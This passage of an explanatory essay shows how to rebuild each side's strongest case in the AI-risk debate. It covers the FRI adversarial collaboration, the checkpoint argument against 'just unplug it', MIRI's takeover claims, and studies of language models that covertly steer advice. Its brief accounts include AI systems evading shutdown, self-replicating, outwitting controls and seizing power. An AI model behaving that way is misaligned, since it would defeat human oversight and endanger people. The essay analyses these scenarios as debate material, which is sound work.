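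They also need more than a handful of judges. Suppose ten judges each see one imitation and one genuine text, and have to say which is which. If they all guess at random, there is a 17% chance that at least seven will be right. A writer whose imitation was perfect could therefore appear to have failed by chance.

### Whether meeting the opposing case changes minds

Even people who read a fair statement of the opposing case don't judge it neutrally. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge report two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger than arguments they disagreed with, and thought up objections to the opposing ones. This is reasonable up to a point, because good evidence for a conclusion is grounds to suspect a mistake in an argument against it, but people whose original evidence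 was one-sided would react the same way.

Hearing both sides can even make people more certain of their own view. Stanley, a psychologist at Duke University, and colleagues had people consider many reasons for and against a position. Those who didn't change their position often became more confident that it was the better one.

Stubbornness could produce this result, but so could an impartial response to the reasons. Suppose that 100 people start at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 means they support a policy. After reading the reasons, half of them move up by 15 points and the other half move down by 15. Those who moved down are now at 45 and have switched sides. Everyone who didn't switch is at 75 and has become more confident, although the average is still 60. To tell stubbornness from impartial updating, researchers also have to look at the people who switched.

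The best-known study of this kind on AI is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts on AI risk who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Over eight weeks in 2023 they read background material, debated one another and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

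At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The gap had shrunk by about a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. With 22 participants, it is hard to tell whether the debate caused this small shift.

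The organizers found moderate evidence that the disagreement wasn't caused by the two groups misunderstanding each other's arguments. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of it either. One of the most useful questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected the answer to even the best question to reduce their disagreement only slightly.

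The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. When the organizers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, and how much evidence people should need before believing in a danger with no precedent. The forecasts are from 2023, and some of the participants have probably changed theirs since then because AI has advanced so quickly.

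If the organizers were right about how well the groups understood each other, ending all misrepresentation wouldn't end the disagreement about AI risk. But the participants had agreed to spend weeks debating the subject and already had firm, well-informed opinions. The other side's case did little to move them, but the project doesn't show how it would affect a newcomer who had heard only the weakest version of it from its opponents.

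## How to rebuild a side's strongest case from a hostile summary

Someone who has heard about a side only from its opponents can still find out what its best case is. Most of the work is reading people the opponents didn't mention. The steps are:

1. Separate the words the critic quotes from the words the critic supplies. Only the quotations show what the other side said.
2. Note whom the critic chose and what the critic concedes. Concessions are usually reliable, because opponents rarely concede more than they have to.
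3. Ask what larger claim the weak argument supports. Better arguments may support the same claim.
4. Find a defender whom people on that side recommend.
5. Write the case out as premises and a conclusion, which shows whether anything is missing.
6. Show the result to someone who holds the view, and correct it.
7. Only then judge it.

Judging the argument comes last because people start thinking up objections as soon as they read an argument they dislike, as Taber and Lodge's participants did. Anyone who judges the argument while still writing down its premises will probably choose premises that are easy to attack.

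"Just unplug it" is a poor summary of the sceptics, and "a doomer cult running a psy op" is a poor summary of people worried about AI risk. A reader can still rebuild a serious argument from either slogan.

### Starting from "just unplug it"

Schmidt's version began with people noticing the danger, which the slogan leaves out. He is also a poor representative of the view today. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues mention that by 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious use.

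Swoboda and colleagues reject the argument, but they concede that people worried about AI rely on the same idea. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months, which makes sense only if people can still stop AI development.

The larger claim is that humanity will get many chances to notice and correct a dangerous system before it causes a catastrophe. In *Why They Disagree*, unplugging is one item in a longer argument that four speakers made, which adds that societies already manage powerful agents with safeguards and laws. Swoboda and colleagues call their version the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They draw on Schmidt, on Pinker, whose advice about an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one", and on a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and others, who argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity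 and chips. As premises, it runs:

1. An AI able to threaten humanity would first have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it runs on, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their ability to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have a chance to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent a catastrophe by making the right decisions.

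Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints after a superintelligence has been built would help much, because a system far better than people at almost everything would foresee attempts to limit it. They see more promise in an earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build one. But that checkpoint works only if developers can recognize a dangerous system in advance and rivals agree to stop. New models have surprised their own developers, and none of the leading companies joined the 2023 pause.

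A sceptic could reply that the first half of this verdict is almost true by definition, since anything that outthinks people at everything will outthink them about off switches. The sceptic's claim is about the long series of weaker systems that come first. The reconstruction's conclusion is also too modest, because even the most pessimistic camp agrees that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that predicts extinction by default, asks governments to create an "off switch" for the development of the most advanced AI. To show that the risk is small, a sceptic has to add that people probably *will* intervene in time.

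Writers whom sceptics recommend do argue for this. The canon Gyges assembled relies heavily on Beren Millidge's blog. Millidge wants thorough audits of leading models and thinks keeping AI aligned takes constant adjustment, like steering. Gyges adds that nobody can train a leading model in a basement, so there are only about five companies to watch.

The fullest version is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain workers. Organizations adopt technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and won't trust a system with important decisions until it has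 proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list many controls that fall between trusting a system completely and approving its every action. These include audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and limiting its access to what its task requires. They think companies have commercial reasons to use such controls. For example, Cruise, which put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

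In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace gives a reason to expect enough time for all this. She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, and that individual intelligence matters much less. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would presumably speed up some research without overtaking civilization. She adds that AI may well help improve AI, but that this feedback loop can be slow.

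Together, these writers support a better argument than the original:

1. Any system able to cause a catastrophe will come after years of weaker systems with similar faults.
2. People will notice those faults while the damage is still small.
3. Organizations will withhold power from systems that haven't proved reliable.
4. There will be several kinds of control, and a catastrophe would require all of them to fail.
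5. Therefore people will probably correct a dangerous system in time.

Readers can check this reconstruction against *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor agree on with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view would have failed if AI able to do virtually everything people do were developed and deployed within a decade. So they don't claim that checkpoints would work however fast AI advanced, and their case depends most on the first premise. They also say that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems, which makes the third premise partly a recommendation.

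The fourth premise depends on whether the controls fail independently. If five independent controls each have an even chance of catching a dangerous system, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. But if there is also a 20% chance that something, such as a race between companies, disables all five at once, the chance of missing it rises to 22.5%. Much of the disagreement between Swoboda and colleagues and the sceptics is about how likely such a shared failure is.

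One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples raises a doubt about the second premise. A widely known program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. People did find the fault, as the argument predicts, but only once hospitals were using the program.

The first premise has probably weakened most since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, says both predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal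 assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. With 2026 nearly over, anyone using his argument should find out what he thinks now.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the third premise doesn't cover attackers, who needn't wait for cautious organizations to adopt anything. In response, they propose strengthening the likely targets, such as hospitals and power grids, and admit that the American government has done little of this.

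### Starting from "a doomer cult running a psy op"

"Psy op" was Musk's term, and "doomer cult" was a line of attack Johnston found in hostile posts. Neither phrase comes from anything a worried person has said about AI, so the slogan contains no argument to repair. The slogan is about Coxon and the Berkeley rationalists. Among their critics, Goertzel concedes that Coxon is sincere, and Karpf says the same of the wider group. A reader who trusts these two critics can already drop the idea that the warnings are deliberate lies.

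The slogan attacks the claim that AI companies may be about to build something that kills everyone, and that governments should stop them or slow them down. MIRI is the obvious choice for a defender whom this camp recommends. Rob Bensinger wrote most of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it, and MIRI offers it as an introduction for newcomers. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

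Most worried people are less certain than that, so a fair reconstruction also needs a more moderate text. The best known is a one-sentence statement in which the Center for AI Safety calls for making the prevention of extinction by AI "a global priority", like the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed it. The statement gives no reasons, but Grace outlines the usual ones before she criticizes them. Her outline largely matches MIRI's.

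MIRI makes five claims:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. Superintelligent AI will very likely behave as though it is pursuing goals.
3. It will very likely pursue the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal to humanity.
5. Governments can prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive response.

MIRI supports the first claim by pointing out that, within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Computers are also much faster than brains and easier to enlarge. The best objection comes from a critic who called Go a cherry-picked example in the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*. Grace notes that chess programs took about four decades to get from amateur to champion. If AIs of roughly human ability are around for several years before much better ones, people can study them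 and use them for safety work. One critic thought a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

For the second claim, MIRI uses the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult tasks despite surprises needs the same persistence, whether or not it has feelings. Grace objects that persistence comes in degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature, but it doesn't try to raise money for better heating. An AI could run a company's marketing well without looking for every possible way to increase sales, and customers would have good reason to prefer it to one that did.

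The third claim rests on how developers make AI. They adjust a huge network until it behaves well, rather than writing goals into it, and that good behavior doesn't show what the system will do in situations unlike its training. MIRI adds that developers can't properly rehearse the most important situation, in which a system could take power, because a system without that chance is in a different position. Grace replies that image generators have learned what human faces look like without anyone listing the parts, and they almost never leave out the nose, so AI might learn human values just as accurately. MIRI would answer that a system can know what people want, and do well on an ethics test, without wanting the same things.

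MIRI defends the fourth claim by arguing that more resources and fewer rivals would help with almost any goal. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, just as builders don't hate the crabgrass on a construction site. Grace objects that this ignores how hard it would be to take over. Ruling the universe might help her find romance, but trying to conquer it for that reason would be ridiculous. Whether an AI would reason differently depends on how easily it could take over, a factual question that the argument doesn't settle. She also thinks a similar argument would show that large corporations are about to destroy the world, since they pursue goals that differ from humanity's and are more capable than any individual.

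The fifth claim is about policy. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, with governments tracking the necessary hardware and allowing advanced work only at monitored sites. Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They argue that rivals can catch up with the leading models within months, so a ban would need ever tighter controls on what people may publish and research. If they are right, the ban is a bad idea, but the first four claims could still be true.

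The moderate case uses the same four claims with less confidence. Even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence, a 90% chance of extinction requires the four claims to average more than 97% probability. A person who gives each claim 70% gets a 24% chance of extinction, which is far below MIRI's figure but still ample reason to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement.

Showing the case to people who hold it produces corrections here too. One critic in the LessWrong comments would have been less critical if MIRI had argued only that AI poses very large risks and that survival is uncertain. A contributor to the essay replied that it was an opening argument, and that answers to the strongest objections would appear in a resource that already ran to 200,000 words. Another defender admitted that a passage about how quickly AI overtakes people was exaggerated. The forum version also has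 AI "vastly surpassing" human abilities at board games, while the page on MIRI's site, last modified in December 2025, has only "surpassing", so a careful critic would quote the newer version.

The first claim looks stronger than it did in 2025, given AI's progress in mathematics since then. The third is harder to assess, but prominent sceptics accept part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in *Common Ground* that alignment is unsolved, and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They disagree with MIRI mostly about whether other controls can handle this. The fourth claim seems the most vulnerable to Grace's objections, because it needs an estimate of what a takeover would require and MIRI mostly offers analogies.

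None of the five claims depends on anything about Berkeley, effective altruism or Coxon's publicist.

### When an improved argument misleads

Rebuilding an argument can go too far. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey illustrate the iron man with a 2012 television interview. The journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party could oppose raising taxes when Ronald Reagan had raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top tax rate fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. That was a better argument, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl look badly informed when she had been right.

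Aikin and Casey give four rough criteria for when improving an argument is a mistake:

1. The improved argument clearly isn't likely to be relevant or successful.
2. Improving and answering it would take more time than people have, and more important issues are waiting.
3. A respectful answer would encourage the speaker to make more bad arguments.
4. The improvement makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man.

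The fourth is a danger with "just unplug it". Bostrom and Hinton were answering something people really say. Anyone who claims that Schmidt was making Narayanan and Kapoor's argument all along does to them what the blogger did to Stahl. Crediting the better argument to the people who made it avoids this.

The second and third apply to both sides' anonymous posters. If a stranger writes that AI will wake up and hate us, a reader doesn't need to spend time turning the remark into MIRI's five claims, because MIRI has already published them. Aikin and Casey still see good uses for iron men, particularly in teaching. When a student makes a clumsy objection, a teacher who restates it well shows the student how to contribute next time.

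Critics also complain that steel men often express the builder's own view. People find an argument strong when it starts from things they already believe, so when they improve an opponent's case, they tend to keep what they find plausible and drop what they find strange, which may be the part that matters most to the opponent.

Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" than with presenting the arguments clearly. They don't attribute the premises to any particular critic, which avoids misquoting individuals but means that the result may be a case no sceptic has endorsed. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Grace isn't a typical sceptic either. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", although she doesn't see how anyone could think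 it overwhelmingly likely.

A reconstruction can lose part of the original argument, as their Distraction Argument does. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. They find this largely unsupported. California's governor, for example, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

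That is good evidence against the idea that politicians ignore present harms. But a 2023 Nature editorial that Swoboda and colleagues cite also complained that the extinction story lets a narrow group of executives and technologists lead the discussion while others go unheard. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the statement on extinction. A critic such as Ball could answer that signing a statement is different from deciding what the debate is about. The formal version leaves little room for that answer, whether or not it is right.

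### Asking opponents whether the restatement is right

Under Dennett's version of Rapoport's rules, the opponent judges whether the critic has restated their position well. The first of the four steps is the fair restatement that Younis tried to test, which should be good enough for the opponent to say, in effect, "I wish I'd put it that way". The critic then lists points of agreement, especially any that aren't widely accepted, and next mentions anything learned from the opponent. The critic may object only after that.

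The exchange under *The Problem* includes an attempt at the first step. In an argument over MIRI's claim that developers will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", one participant offered to put the point "in my words, such that I endorse it". The restatement compared cars with satellites. Crash tests are informative because the cars people drive are almost exact copies of the tested ones. Engineers can test a satellite's parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity, so some uncertainty remains until launch.

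This helpful explanation moves the argument on to how much an AI that can't take over resembles one that can. But the participant's standard, "such that I endorse it", makes the person restating the view its judge, whereas Dennett wants the approval of the person who holds it.

The same discussion shows what goes wrong without that approval. A defender of MIRI's position complained that optimists usually deny there is a leap between testing weak systems and relying on powerful ones. A critic replied, "I'm definitely not trying to defend the position of your dumbest interlocutor." Another participant quoted several researchers who accept that the leap exists but disagree about how much people can learn before making it. The defender had met many people with the weaker view and was responding to them while talking to someone who held a better one.

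*Common Ground* comes closer to Dennett's second step. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a draft, and authors from both camps revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views. The finished paper has eleven points of agreement. For example, both camps want developers to be open about their safety measures and think a secret, rapid improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

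A joint statement like this is a better guide to either camp than anything the other camp has written alone. It covers only the people who signed it, though, and MIRI didn't take part. Joint statements can also be wrong. The signers all expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but its results in mathematics a year after the statement already make that look doubtful.

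An ideological Turing test is stricter than Rapoport's rules, because the judges don't know which text comes from an opponent and can't give credit for politeness. Passing the test shows that the writer understands what people on the other side believe. A steel man is useful for finding out whether their conclusion might be true, so it can use arguments that none of them has thought of.

Someone who has met a side only through its opponents should try to pass the test before building a steel man. Until they pass, they can't tell whether their steel man improves on the side's real case or replaces it. Even experts find this difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor titled one section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

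Few readers can organize a panel of judges, but a forum post can serve much the same purpose. A reader who writes "Here is what I think you believe. What have I got wrong?" will usually get corrections within a day. If holders of the view disagree about the corrections, as MIRI's defenders and its worried critics do, there are two cases to rebuild.

### Asking a language model for the other side's case

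A chatbot can write the case for any view in seconds. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 help in judging how far to trust that case, but they measure only which side a model takes or how persuasive it is. Neither measure shows whether people who hold a view would recognize the model's account of it, which is what an ideological Turing test checks.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of request. In one, the user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for a view, in the voice of someone who holds it. In the other, the user mentions leaning towards the view and asks for help thinking it through. According to the paper's subtitle, models "covertly steer advice toward their own opinions", so asking for an argument seems a safer way to rebuild an opponent's case than asking for help. But the paper's judge was told to score only the direction and strength of support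 and to ignore the argument's quality and accuracy, so a bad argument for the view could still get a high score.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) includes a set-up in which a model defends an assigned position while a judge asks it probing questions over two rounds. If models argue less persuasively for positions they don't share, as the title suggests, their version of one side in the AI debate may be weaker than their version of the other, and users often won't know which.

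The wording of the question also matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics, using matched questions that favoured one side or the other. Switching between the two sides' preferred vocabularies moved the models' answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building a side's assumptions into the question moved them by 1.14 points. A change of vocabulary alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models with downloadable weights, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. Models also shifted their answers when users stated their own politics.

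The topics were political, so the effect could be larger or smaller for AI risk. But someone who asks a model why "the doomer cult" thinks AI will kill everybody may well get a different answer from someone who asks why "some researchers" fear extinction. It makes sense to leave out one's own opinion, ask once in each side's vocabulary, and compare the answers. It also makes sense to ask which writers the side recommends and then read them, since a model may blend the views of people who disagree into a single position.

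A model can be most useful in the fifth step, where it can break a long essay into premises and point out a missing one. The draft should still go to a person who holds the view, because a model playing that role may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the draft, especially if they are the same model.
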